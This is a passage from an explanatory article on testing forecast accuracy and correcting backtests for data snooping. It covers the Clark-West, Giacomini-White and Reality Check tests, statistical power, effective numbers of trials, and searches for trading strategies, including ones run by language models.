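| 2 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.00 | 9.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average | | | 2.31 | 2.56 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The larger model has the higher squared error, by 0.25. After subtracting the squared gap of 1.00 from its error, it is ahead by 0.75. Dividing by the standard error of 1.70 gives a statistic of 0.44, far below the critical value of 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. (A real test would also need many more than four months.)

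Clark and West checked the method on simulated monthly returns with a useless predictor that changes as slowly as the dividend-price ratio. When the regression used the latest 120 months, its squared error averaged 0.24 above the baseline's 18.0, and the adjustment cut the difference to 0.01. Across 48 simulated settings, a test that should reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time had a median rejection rate of 0.8% without the adjustment and 8.0% with it. The adjusted test can still reject too often when forecasts overlap. With 120 forecasts of the year ahead, it rejected up to 18.8% of the time, and a bootstrap, which estimates the critical value by simulation, reduced this to about 11%.

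### Information without accuracy

Clark and West also forecast the monthly excess return of the S&P 500 from January 1964 to December 2004, using the dividend-price ratio.

| Regression window | Baseline squared error | Model squared error | Unadjusted statistic | Adjusted statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest 120 months | 18.92 | 19.57 | −2.00 | 0.04 |
| All past data | 18.91 | 19.14 | −0.63 | 1.17 |

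The adjusted statistic of 0.04 is what a useless predictor would give, so the unadjusted −2.00 is not evidence that the dividend-price ratio is a harmful one. When the forecasts use all past data, the adjusted statistic is 1.17, slightly below the usual 10% critical value of 1.282 but above a more exact one that Todd Clark and Michael McCracken tabulated for this design. This is at best weak evidence that the ratio has some predictive information.

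But forecasts using the ratio were less accurate than the historical mean with either window, with out-of-sample R-squared of −3.4% and −1.2%. The same authors' forecasts of US GDP growth show the difference more clearly. Adding an index of economic activity to a rolling regression raised the squared error from 3.89 to 3.93, yet the adjusted statistic was 2.07, significant at the 5% level. The index contained information about growth, but estimating its coefficients reduced accuracy by more than that information improved it.

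A significant Clark-West statistic doesn't show that a forecast was more accurate. A paper that reports the statistic should report the out-of-sample R-squared next to it.

### Testing the whole method

For a forecaster, estimation noise is part of the cost of using a model. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, which *Econometrica* published in 2006, accordingly test the forecasting method: the model together with its estimation procedure and the length of its training window. Their null hypothesis is that, given everything known today, the two methods have the same expected loss tomorrow:

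$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{t+1}(\hat f_t) - L_{t+1}(\hat g_t) \mid \mathcal{F}_t\big] = 0 .$$

The forecasts $\hat f_t$ and $\hat g_t$ use estimated coefficients. The test requires a training window of limited length, which rules out expanding windows, so that estimation noise never disappears. This restriction lets the test compare both nested and non-nested models, including those from Bayesian and nonparametric methods.

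To run the test, the researcher chooses a few variables known when each forecast is made, such as a constant and the latest loss differential. The researcher then multiplies each day's differential by the previous day's values of these variables, regresses a column of ones on the products, and multiplies the uncentred R-squared by the number of forecasts. Under the null hypothesis, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables. With only a constant, this amounts to a Diebold-Mariano test of two methods that use rolling windows.

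Equal accuracy is a peculiar hypothesis for nested models. If the true expected return is $\mu$, the expected difference in squared error between forecasts $f$ and $g$ is

$$(f-g)(f+g-2\mu),$$

which is zero only if the forecasts are equal or $\mu$ lies exactly halfway between them. Against a forecast of zero, the true expected return would have to be exactly half of the model's forecast every day. McCracken (2020), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, stresses how unlikely this is. If returns are in fact unpredictable, the null hypothesis is false and no change is strictly better. A rejection is therefore not evidence of skill until the researcher has checked which method it favours.

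### When the better forecast changes

A model that lowers squared error by 2% in the first half of a test and raises it by 2% in the second has no average advantage, but a forecaster would want to know when to use it. Giacomini and White's method gives a rule for this. The forecaster regresses the loss differentials (model minus baseline) on the chosen variables, predicts the next differential, and uses whichever method has the lower predicted loss. For example, suppose the regression predicts a differential of 4 plus 0.2 times the latest one. After a differential of −50 it predicts −6, so the forecaster uses the model. After +50 it predicts 14, so the forecaster uses the baseline. This switching rule is itself a forecasting method, so it needs its own test on later data.

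In simulations with about 370 observations, Giacomini and White's test detected persistence in loss differentials more than half the time when the correlation between successive differentials was between 0.15 and 0.2.

In 2010, Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed computing the Diebold-Mariano statistic over a window that moves through the test period and plotting it against time. Because the researcher is looking at the largest of many values, the critical value has to be higher. If the window covers 30% of the test period, it is about 3 instead of 1.96. A researcher who picks out the best years by eye and applies the ordinary threshold to them will find skill far too often.

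### How much data a small gain needs

The power of these tests follows from a short calculation. Suppose a forecast is correctly scaled, its coefficients are known, and it explains a share $R^2$ of the variance $\sigma^2$ of returns, with the baseline forecasting zero. The Clark-West average is then $2R^2\sigma^2$ and the standard deviation of one period's value is about $2\sigma^2\sqrt{R^2}$. Over $T$ periods the expected statistic is

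$$t \approx \sqrt{T R^2},$$

which is also about the t-statistic of an ordinary regression on the same data. The Diebold-Mariano average is only $R^2\sigma^2$, with the same standard deviation, so its statistic is half as large and needs four times the data. For a trading rule, the expected t-statistic of its average excess return is its annual Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years.

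| True effect | Years for an expected statistic of 2 (Clark-West or t-test) | Years with Diebold-Mariano |
|---|---|---|
| Daily R-squared of 0.5% | 3 | 13 |
| Monthly R-squared of 0.5% | 67 (800 months) | 267 |
| Monthly R-squared of 2% | 17 | 67 |
| Sharpe ratio of 0.5 | 16 | Does not apply |

An expected test statistic of 2 gives only about a 50% chance of a significant result. Raising that chance to 80% requires a sample roughly twice as long in each case. Real studies need even longer samples because they have to estimate the coefficients.

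On 966 days, a correctly scaled forecast would need an R-squared of 1.7% to have an expected Diebold-Mariano statistic of 2. By the link between R-squared and direction described earlier, that means predicting the direction correctly on about 59% of days. For the Clark-West statistic to have the same expected value, the forecast would need an R-squared of 0.4%, or the correct direction on about 54% of days.

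Showing that a rule beats buy-and-hold takes more years of data than showing that it beats cash. The coin-tossing rule described earlier has a correlation of about 0.71 with buy-and-hold. If a rule with that correlation has a Sharpe ratio of 0.7 and buy-and-hold has 0.5, the expected test statistic for the difference in Sharpe ratios reaches 2 after about 59 years.

Clark and West's simulations match the formula if their predictor's R-squared was 0.17%, as the parameters they list imply, rather than the figure of about 5% they state. With 360 monthly forecasts and a predictor that had a real effect, their adjusted test detected it in 19% of samples at the 10% level, and the unadjusted test in 3%. An R-squared of 0.17% gives an expected statistic of 0.8, which fits the adjusted test's low detection rate. An R-squared of 5% would give an expected statistic above 4, and the adjusted test would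 almost always detect the effect.

### Planting a signal to measure power

The formulas assume well-behaved returns and a correctly scaled forecast, but a researcher can measure power directly by planting a known signal in realistic data and counting how often the full procedure finds it. Upadhyay did this for the study of futures on the Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500. The planted data kept the real sizes of the one-minute returns but replaced their signs, so that each minute repeated the previous minute's direction with a chosen probability (50% means no signal).

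A series of forecasts counted as a detection only if it had a lower absolute error than a forecast of no change, a significant Diebold-Mariano statistic on squared error, and a significant positive rank correlation with the outcomes. The table shows the number of detections in 11 simulated series of 2,000 forecasts each. The "oracle" is a forecaster who knows the planted rule. TiRex and Chronos-2 are pretrained models.

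| Market and horizon | Chance of repeating direction | Oracle | Ridge regression | TiRex | Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100, 5 minutes | 70% | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nasdaq-100, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| S&P 500, 5 minutes | 80% | 11 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Nasdaq-100, 30 minutes | 80% | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The oracle column matters most because the oracle rarely succeeded below about 60%. No forecaster could have passed reliably in that range, so a failure on real data is not evidence against signals that weak. Upadhyay had planned to go no higher than 55% and extended the range only after the oracle failed there. The ridge regression had an advantage over the pretrained models because Upadhyay fitted it on series from the same planted process.

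Even an 80% signal fades quickly as the horizon grows. The expected direction shrinks by a factor of 0.6 each minute, so the predictable part of a move never exceeds about 1.5 times the typical one-minute move. The typical 30-minute move is about 11 times the one-minute move, so only about 2% of its variance can be forecast, and the oracle's error was only 1% below that of a no-change forecast.

Upadhyay also set the smallest improvement worth claiming before opening the test data: an absolute error at least 0.5% below that of a no-change forecast, with a 95% interval entirely below the no-change error. No pretrained model achieved this in any of 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market. In a separate calculation for a rule that trades the sign of each forecast, a profit after trading costs could not be ruled out in 60% of the Nasdaq-100 combinations, because the upper 95% limit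 on profit per trade was above the cost. The largest limit was 13.1 index points, against a cost of 0.85.

Any study that reports no skill should also state the smallest effect it could have detected. Later researchers can use a result such as "no improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting an R-squared of 1%". If the study reports only "no significant improvement", they can't tell whether the test was good or too weak to detect skill.

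### Do out-of-sample tests deserve their prestige?

Splitting the data reduces statistical power. Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian argued in 2005 that researchers who want to know whether a predictor contains any information should test it on the whole sample, because an out-of-sample test of the same hypothesis discards data.

Hansen and Timmermann (2013), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, worked out what gets discarded. Their result covers nested regressions re-estimated on all past data. Take the total reduction in squared error over the test period, divided by the error variance. For one added predictor and errors of constant variance, it is approximately

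$$W_{\text{full}} - W_{\text{initial}} + \ln \rho ,$$

where $W$ is the squared t-statistic of the predictor, on the full sample or on the initial training sample, and $\rho$ is the fraction of the data used for initial training. The evidence in the training sample counts against the predictor. To have the same power with three quarters of the data in the initial sample as with one quarter, a researcher needs 73% more data.

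Suppose the full-sample t-statistic is 2.5 and the training sample is the first half. If the predictor worked equally well throughout, its first-half t-statistic would be about 1.77, and the formula gives 6.25 − 3.13 − 0.69 = 2.43, which is above the 5% critical value of about 1.6. If most of the evidence came early, with a first-half t-statistic of 2.2, the result is 0.72 and the predictor fails. The test therefore discards good evidence about whether the predictor ever mattered, but its result is useful to someone who wants to use the predictor next year, because it shows that the predictor may have faded.

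Diebold (2015), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, objected to how economists had come to use the Diebold-Mariano test. He thought the claim that out-of-sample comparison protects against overfitting was largely false. A researcher can keep trying models until one wins out of sample. He recommended full-sample procedures for comparing models, but still saw a use for out-of-sample comparisons in showing how forecasts performed "during particular historical episodes".

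Giacomini and White accept that out-of-sample tests lose power when the question concerns the true coefficients of a stable process. But they argue that a forecaster needs to know about actual errors, which include estimation noise and the effects of changing markets, and that out-of-sample tests measure these errors.

In *Comment*, a reply to Diebold, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) defend the belief that useless models are less likely to pass out-of-sample tests than in-sample ones. They simulated 50 observations and a pool of useless predictors, fitted every possible regression with a fixed number of predictors, and compared each with the true model. In-sample, a single regression with four predictors beat the true model by a chosen margin 5% of the time. Out-of-sample, they had to try 4,845 regressions, all the ways to choose four predictors from 20, before the best of them had a 5% chance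 of doing so. This is because of the overfitting described earlier, in which useless coefficients worsen the out-of-sample fit by about as much as they improve the in-sample fit.

Hansen and Timmermann note that the Clark-West adjustment weakens this protection, because the adjustment compensates larger models for the handicap that stops them from winning by luck. They also note that the search over split dates described earlier can more than quadruple a 5% rate of false rejections. Their simulated training and test samples were equally informative, but the handicap is smaller when the test is short relative to the training period. The handicap from $k$ useless coefficients, measured in error variances, is generally about $k$ times the length of the test divided by the length of the training period, so four useless predictors with 20 years of training and two years of testing lose only 0.4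 error variances. A trading rule with fixed settings, such as buying when the index is above its 200-day average, estimates no coefficients and so has no handicap. Out-of-sample testing therefore doesn't protect a researcher who tries thousands of such rules.

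## How does choosing the best backtest create skill that is not there?

A researcher who tests thousands of trading rules will find some that did well, even if none has any value. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, compare this to a well-known swindle. A forecaster emails 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. Each month the forecaster drops everyone who received the wrong forecast and splits the rest again. After ten months, ten people have seen ten correct forecasts in a row and know nothing about the other 10,230. A researcher who reports only the best of many backtests may be honest, but leaves readers in much the same position, because they don't see the other results.

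### The best of many noisy scores

A rule with a true Sharpe ratio of zero is worthless, but its measured Sharpe ratio will still differ from zero by chance. The standard error is roughly $1/\sqrt{Y}$ over $Y$ years, or 0.45 over five years. Hourly data would not reduce this error, because it depends only on the length of the history.

One worthless rule has a 1.3% chance of showing a Sharpe ratio above 1 over five years. With 100 independent worthless rules, the chance that at least one does so is 72%. The average of the highest score among $N$ such rules, in standard errors, is approximately

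$$(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, $e \approx 2.718$ and $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. Multiplying by $1/\sqrt{Y}$ turns this into an annual Sharpe ratio.

| Independent worthless rules | Average best score (standard errors) | Best Sharpe ratio over 5 years | Best Sharpe ratio over 20 years | Years of data at which the best averages 1 |
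|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.57 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 10.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 14.9 |

The best of 45 independent, worthless rules tested on five years of data has a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average, and it exceeds 1 in about 44% of searches. Bailey and colleagues overstate this when they warn that anyone who tries more than 45 independent configurations on that much data is "almost guaranteed" to find a Sharpe ratio of 1.

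The scores grow slowly because large values are very rare under a bell curve. The chance that one score exceeds $x$ standard errors falls roughly like $e^{-x^2/2}$. The best of $N$ scores lies near the point where about one of them should be higher, so $N e^{-x^2/2} \approx 1$, which gives

$$x \approx \sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

This is an upper bound on the average, and it gives 3.03 for 100 rules, against 2.53 in the table. Under this square-root-of-log law, the first few trials add the most inflation, so a researcher who tries only a few versions already produces much of the inflation of a huge search. Over five years, going from one rule to ten raises the winner's average Sharpe ratio by 0.70, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by only 0.27.

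Bailey and colleagues also generated a single series of 1,000 daily random-walk prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the day of entry, the holding period, the stop-loss and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations bought on the 11th business day of each month and held for four days. It had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a standard test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1% that its true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

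### In-sample winners and walk-forward winners

Nikolopoulos ran this experiment on a larger scale. Each simulation has $K$ independent strategies and 2,520 days (about ten years) of random returns with no signal. The simulated researcher picks the strategy with the largest absolute in-sample t-statistic, because the researcher could trade a losing rule in reverse. The researcher then tests that strategy on walk-forward data not used in the selection. The table shows averages over 1,000 simulations.

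| Strategies tried | Winner's in-sample t-statistic | Winner's walk-forward t-statistic | In-sample winners that look significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.90 | 0.81 | 40.2% |
| 100 | 2.79 | 0.82 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 3.48 | 0.80 | 100% |

The in-sample column follows the growth law for $2K$ strategies, because each of the $K$ strategies can also be run in reverse. The walk-forward column stays near 0.80, the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No matter how many strategies are tried, the winner does no better on new data than a strategy picked at random.

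Nikolopoulos mainly measures inflation by the difference between the two t-statistics, which is 2.68 for 1,000 strategies. Their ratio would be less reliable because it becomes very large when the walk-forward statistic is close to zero.

Bailey and colleagues argue that real strategies chosen this way often do worse than chance afterwards. In one simulation, they forced every strategy to have the same average return over the whole history, so a good first half had to be followed by a bad second half. In another, each strategy's cumulative profit tended to return to a fixed level. Later losses were built into both simulations, so they show what can happen if profits tend to reverse, but not that profits usually do.

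### Why correlated trials count for fewer

A researcher who tests a 50-day moving average and then a 51-day one has made little more than one independent attempt. The two rules hold the same position on nearly every day, so chance affects their results almost equally. The growth law should be applied to the number of independent attempts, called the *effective number of trials*.

Nikolopoulos calculates it from the correlations $\rho_{ij}$ between the strategies' t-statistics:

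$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_i\sum_j \rho_{ij}^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. If the strategies are uncorrelated, the double sum contains only the $K$ ones on the diagonal, and $K_{\text{eff}} = K$. If they are all identical, it contains $K^2$ ones, and $K_{\text{eff}} = 1$. Five unrelated groups of 100 identical strategies give $500^2/(5 \times 100^2) = 5$.

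The correlations need to be estimated carefully, because unrelated strategies look slightly related by chance. With 500 independent strategies and 250 days of data, the raw formula counts only about 166 as independent. Nikolopoulos shrinks the estimated correlations towards zero, which removes nearly all of this error.

$K_{\text{eff}}$ works well when strategies come in groups of near-copies. In simulations of 500 strategies split into 5, 50 and 500 independent groups, the best strategy's in-sample t-statistic averaged 1.57, 2.54 and 3.26, close to the 1.63, 2.57 and 3.27 predicted from $K_{\text{eff}}$.

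Treating $K_{\text{eff}}$ as the number of independent strategies predicts too little inflation when strategies are similar but not identical. With 500 strategies that all have a correlation of 0.8 with one another, $K_{\text{eff}}$ is only 1.6, and the predicted t-statistic of the winner is 1.01. The simulated average was 2.07, about what 14 independent strategies would produce. The prediction is too low because each score has a shared part, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8}$, and its own part, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.2}$. The shared part contributes about 0.71 on average, and the best of 500 independent own parts adds about 1.36, for a total of 2.07.

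The same problem affects model tuning. Nikolopoulos tried 400 settings of XGBoost on random returns. $K_{\text{eff}}$ was only 2.9, but the winner's in-sample t-statistic averaged 2.56, as high as the best of about 50 independent strategies. In-sample, 88% of winners looked significant, but only 4.7% did on the walk-forward data. Winners from a penalised linear model, which is less flexible, had an average in-sample t-statistic of 1.82. Converting forecasts into trades partly explains why the XGBoost winners' t-statistics were so high despite the low $K_{\text{eff}}$. Two models with highly correlated forecasts can cross a trading threshold on different days, so their trades and returns are less alike than their forecasts.

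A different formula, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, uses the average correlation $\bar\rho$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\bar\rho}.$$

For 100 trials with a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the Kish formula gives an effective number of 9 independent trials, and Nikolopoulos's formula gives 50. But the best of these trials would score about 2.38 standard errors, as high as the best of 70 independent ones. The Kish formula calculates how many independent trials would give an equally precise average, not how high the best trial will score.

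Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, applied such measures to language models that proposed and tested about 100 trading strategies per search. According to the paper's summary, 100 recorded trials amounted to six to eight independent return streams, but its results table, which uses the Kish formula, gives 14 to 32 for searches of that length. The searches did repeat themselves, since 42% to 69% of the strategies in a typical long search had returns almost identical to those of an earlier one. But using a number as low as seven in the growth law would probably make a lucky winner look too impressive.

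### Running the whole pipeline on data with no signal

A correction based on the number of trials assumes that each backtest was sound. Nikolopoulos proposes a check on the whole research process, from preparing the data to placing simulated trades. The researcher runs the unchanged process on artificial data in which nobody could have made a profit. If the process shows skill there, it would also show skill on real data where none exists.

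There are five kinds of artificial data. The simplest is random noise, and two others have changing volatility but no predictable direction. In a fourth, returns depend on a market-wide factor that cannot be forecast. The fifth imitates the *bid-ask bounce*, in which recorded trades alternate between the price at which dealers buy and the slightly higher price at which they sell. Recorded returns therefore tend to reverse even when the share's value hasn't moved. A rule that bets on reversals appears to profit, although no one could have traded at those prices.

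The process fails the first stage if its walk-forward t-statistic is beyond the threshold in any of five tests, with the thresholds made stricter to account for the number of tests. A process that passes is then run on real data, where the gap between its in-sample and walk-forward results must be no larger than random data would produce. For 1,000 independent strategies, random data produced a gap above 4.12 in 1% of cases.

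The table shows how often four test pipelines produced a t-statistic beyond ±1.96 in simulations. A valid pipeline should do so about 5% of the time.

| Pipeline | In-sample | Walk-forward | Walk-forward, bid-ask bounce data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trades | 5–6% | 5% | 7% |
| Best of 100 noise predictors | 99% or more | 5–6% | 6% |
| Bets on reversals | 5–6% | 4–7% | 100% |
| Uses tomorrow's return | 100% | 100% | 100% |

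The first two columns leave out the bid-ask bounce data. The audit catches the pipeline that uses future data and the one that exploits recording errors. The pipeline that searches 100 noise predictors passes the first stage because its walk-forward test is sound and only its in-sample result is inflated.

The method as written takes its thresholds from simulated runs of the pipeline under test, so a leak in that pipeline would raise the thresholds it is tested against. Nikolopoulos avoided this by taking the thresholds for the published classification from the random-trades pipeline.

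Passing the audit isn't evidence of skill, and the walk-forward test can miss a real but rare signal. In simulations, Nikolopoulos planted a signal in which a large move partly continued the next day. When a tenth of any move larger than one standard deviation carried over, the test detected the signal in 64% of simulations. When a quarter carried over, but only after moves larger than three standard deviations, it detected the signal in 6.5%, barely more than by chance. Moves that large occur about three times in the 1,008 days of the walk-forward period, so the test has very little data on them.

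### Trials that nobody counts

Ordinary choices quickly add up to a search through hundreds of rules, though most researchers would not describe their work that way. Four sets of inputs, five network sizes, three training windows and ten random seeds make 600 combinations.

| Choice | How it becomes a trial |
|---|---|
| Features | Adding an indicator, seeing a worse backtest and removing it |
| Hyperparameters | Trying several learning rates, penalties or network sizes |
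| Random seeds | Training the same network repeatedly and keeping the best run, as in the S&P 500 benchmark described earlier |
| Assets | Testing ten national indices and writing about the two that worked |
| Sample dates | Starting the test after a crash that hurt the model |
| Metrics | Reporting directional accuracy because the RMSE was poor |
| Abandoned ideas | Leaving last year's failed model out of the count |
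| Other researchers' attempts | Choosing a method because it has already worked on the same data |

Choosing among metrics can also make a model with no skill look skilled. If such a model has a 5% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has a 19% chance of passing at least one.

Other researchers' attempts are the hardest to count. Suppose 200 teams each run a single test of one worthless idea on the same history of the S&P 500, at the 5% significance level. About ten will get a significant result by chance without doing anything wrong, and journals are more likely to publish those ten false findings than the other 190 results.

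Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, audited 75 papers that tested trading with language models and found that only 17 (23%) disclose how many designs the researchers tried or adjust for it. About half (52%) do not discuss the search behind their result. Another 31% report a number of trials, but 13 of those 23 papers count random seeds, which show how much results vary between runs of one design. Language models classified the papers, and a second pass on 18 of them agreed on the disclosure of trials 89% of the time.

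Automating the search for strategies increases the number of trials but can also make them easier to count. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gençay (2026) had a language model, GPT-4.1, propose 100 strategies for trading 453 American shares, and recorded every test. The best of the 102 recorded trials had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 from 2017 to 2021, against 1.15 for holding all the shares equally. From 2022 to 2025 its Sharpe ratio was 0.18, against 0.60 for holding the shares. Luck in the selection probably explains much of the fall, but the 95% interval for the later Sharpe ratio ran from −0.80 to 1.14, so four years is too short to rule out a moderate real advantage.

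### How a hold-out set becomes training data

The first score on a hold-out set is a fair estimate, as the walk-forward column of Nikolopoulos's simulation shows. But if the researcher uses that score to decide what to try next, the hold-out set becomes validation data. Among ten versions of a model that have no skill, the best Sharpe ratio on a two-year hold-out set will be about 1.1 on average.

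Feedback can also make the winner's score grow with the square root of the number of rules, much faster than the square root of the logarithm in the growth law. Suppose a researcher scores 100 independent worthless rules on the hold-out set, keeps the 50 or so that made money, and holds equal amounts of each. The surviving rules' scores average about 0.8 standard errors. Combining the rules adds up their gains while their random fluctuations partly cancel, so the combination's t-statistic is about $0.8\sqrt{50} = 5.6$. On two years of data that is a Sharpe ratio of about 4, compared with about 1.8 for the best single rule.

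In automated searches, each strategy builds on the results of earlier ones, so the trials are not independent. *MadEvolve* (2026), which uses language models to evolve trading strategies, applies the growth law to argue that its in-sample Sharpe ratios are unlikely to be flukes. But the law assumes independent trials, and the paper acknowledges that its own are not. Its separate later test period provides better evidence.

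*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm for reusing a hold-out set. The algorithm limits what each query reveals about the hold-out data, so a researcher can check many ideas, each chosen in light of earlier answers, with a provable limit on overfitting. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) found that an attacker could overfit a leaderboard even when it revealed only new records, and that the overfitting was worse when it also showed results for each task. A researcher who looks at a backtest year by year gets similarly detailed feedback.

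In image recognition, reusing test sets seems to have done less harm than the theory suggests. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes how researchers built new test sets for two popular benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after years of reuse. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet, but differences between the old and new images explained most of the fall.

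Stock returns offer much less protection against selecting a lucky result than an image benchmark such as CIFAR-10 does. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the measured accuracy of a 90% accurate model has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, and real improvements have often been larger than that. An annualized Sharpe ratio measured on a five-year hold-out set has a standard error of about 0.45, which is about as large as the advantage a good strategy might have.

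### Why a real signal is also overstated

Even a strategy with real skill usually looks better than it is if it was chosen for its backtest. Gençay describes the winner's score as the sum of a real advantage, which tends to persist on new data, and luck in the selection, which does not. If 100 independent rules all have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5, the best will show about 1.63 over five years, but its future average is still 0.5. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The same bias affects an investor who picks the mutual fund with the best record, according to *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio* (2019).

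A significance threshold has the same effect even with a single rule. Over five years, a rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 needs a measured ratio of at least 0.88 to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. This happens about 20% of the time, and the measured ratio in those cases averages 1.13, more than twice the true value. If only significant results reach readers, these rules will on average seem to get worse when retested, even though the rules have not changed.

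A longer search can also lead to a worse choice. In simulations with five years of daily data, Santoni and colleagues included a genuine strategy among the candidates and raised the number of trials from 20 to 5,000. The selected strategy's median realised Sharpe ratio fell from 1.4 to 0.5, because a worthless strategy became more likely to beat the genuine one by luck.

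## How can a result be corrected for the number of models tried?

A correction for selection compares the best model found in a search with the best result that luck alone would produce in a search of the same size. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest. It multiplies the best model's p-value by the number of models tried, so 0.0004 becomes 0.04 after 100 models. It is valid for any correlation between the models, but it counts a near-copy of an earlier model as a separate attempt, so almost no result can pass it after a few thousand similar models. The five methods below use more information about the search.

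| Correction | What the researcher must have kept | What the result shows | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Check | Every model's daily gain over the baseline | Whether the best model beats the baseline | Poor, erratic models weaken the test |
| Superior predictive ability | The same | The same, with less damage from poor models | Covers only the models in the set |
| Model confidence set | Every model's daily loss | Which models the data cannot separate from the best | Weak data leave nearly every model in the set |
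| Deflated Sharpe ratio | The winner's returns, the number of trials and the spread of their Sharpe ratios | Whether the winner beats a typical lucky winner | Depends on a count that is often unknown |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | Every trial's returns | How often the in-sample winner does badly on other data | A low value does not imply a profit |

### The Reality Check

White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, tests whether the best model in a set beats a baseline. Let $g_{k,t}$ be model $k$'s gain over the baseline on day $t$, such as the reduction in squared error or the extra return. The test has four steps:

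1. Average each model's gains over the $n$ test days and take the largest, $V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar g_k$.
2. Build an artificial test period by drawing days at random from the real one, with repeats. Draw them in blocks of consecutive days, which preserves short-lived patterns, and use the same days for every model.
3. Compute each model's average gain on the artificial period, subtract its real average, and take the largest, $V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar g^*_k - \bar g_k)$.
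4. Repeat the second and third steps 500 times or more. The p-value is the share of the $V^*$ values that exceed $V$.

The subtraction in the third step makes every model on average as good as the baseline in the artificial data, so $V^*$ shows how large the best result gets by luck. Every model is scored on the same artificial days, so near-copies get similar scores and adding them hardly raises the maximum.

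In an example, White forecast the S&P 500's return one day ahead on 758 days from June 1991 to May 1994. The models were all 3,654 linear regressions that use exactly three of 29 indicators based on past prices. The baseline was the historical mean.

| Score | Best model | Baseline | p-value ignoring the search | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE of daily returns | 0.637% | 0.641% | 0.107 | 0.367 |
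| Directional accuracy | 54.7% | 50.8% | 0.0036 | 0.204 |

A researcher who reported only the best model's directional accuracy would have had a very convincing p-value. After the correction, a search of this kind would do as well about one time in five by luck. The Bonferroni correction would give 3,654 × 0.0036 = 13, which is useless as a probability. The rise from 0.0036 to 0.204 is what about 60 independent tests would cause, so the regressions were highly correlated. (That figure is rough, because 0.0036 corresponds to only about two of White's 500 resamples.)

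The proof assumes that the data behave the same way throughout, and for models with estimated coefficients it limits how long the test period can be relative to the training period. It does not strictly cover directional accuracy, for which White relied on simulations. A rejection also gives no information about the other models in the set.

### A century of technical trading rules

The best-known application is to technical trading rules, which are based on patterns in past prices or volume. In 1992 William Brock, Josef Lakonishok and Blake LeBaron reported that all 26 rules they tested on the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986 did better than staying out of the market. They warned that they could not test all the rules jointly. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999) provided that test in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*.

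Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999) argued that counting a single paper's trials isn't enough, because investors had been experimenting with technical trading rules for a century and the rules that happened to work were the ones that reached textbooks and researchers. Even an author who tests only 26 famous rules is therefore using the winners of a much larger search. To approximate that search, they assembled 7,846 rules from five families: filters (buy after a rise of a set percentage), moving averages, support and resistance levels, breakouts from a price channel, and averages of trading volume. Each rule was long, short or out of the market every day.

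| Sample | Rules searched | Best rule's return per year | p-value ignoring the search | Reality Check p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow, 1897–1986 | 26 | 10.1% | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1897–1986 | 7,846 | 18.7% | Below 0.002 | Below 0.002 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | 26 | 8.6% | 0.055 | 0.154 |
| Dow, 1987–1996 | 7,846 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 26 | 4.3% | 0.204 | 0.421 |
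| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 7,846 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

The best of 7,846 useless rules would almost never have earned 18.7% a year over the first 90 years, so the number of rules tried does not explain that result. In the later samples, the correction changes the conclusion. A rule that earned 9.4% a year on S&P 500 futures looks significant when tested alone, but the best of that many useless rules would do at least as well about 91% of the time.

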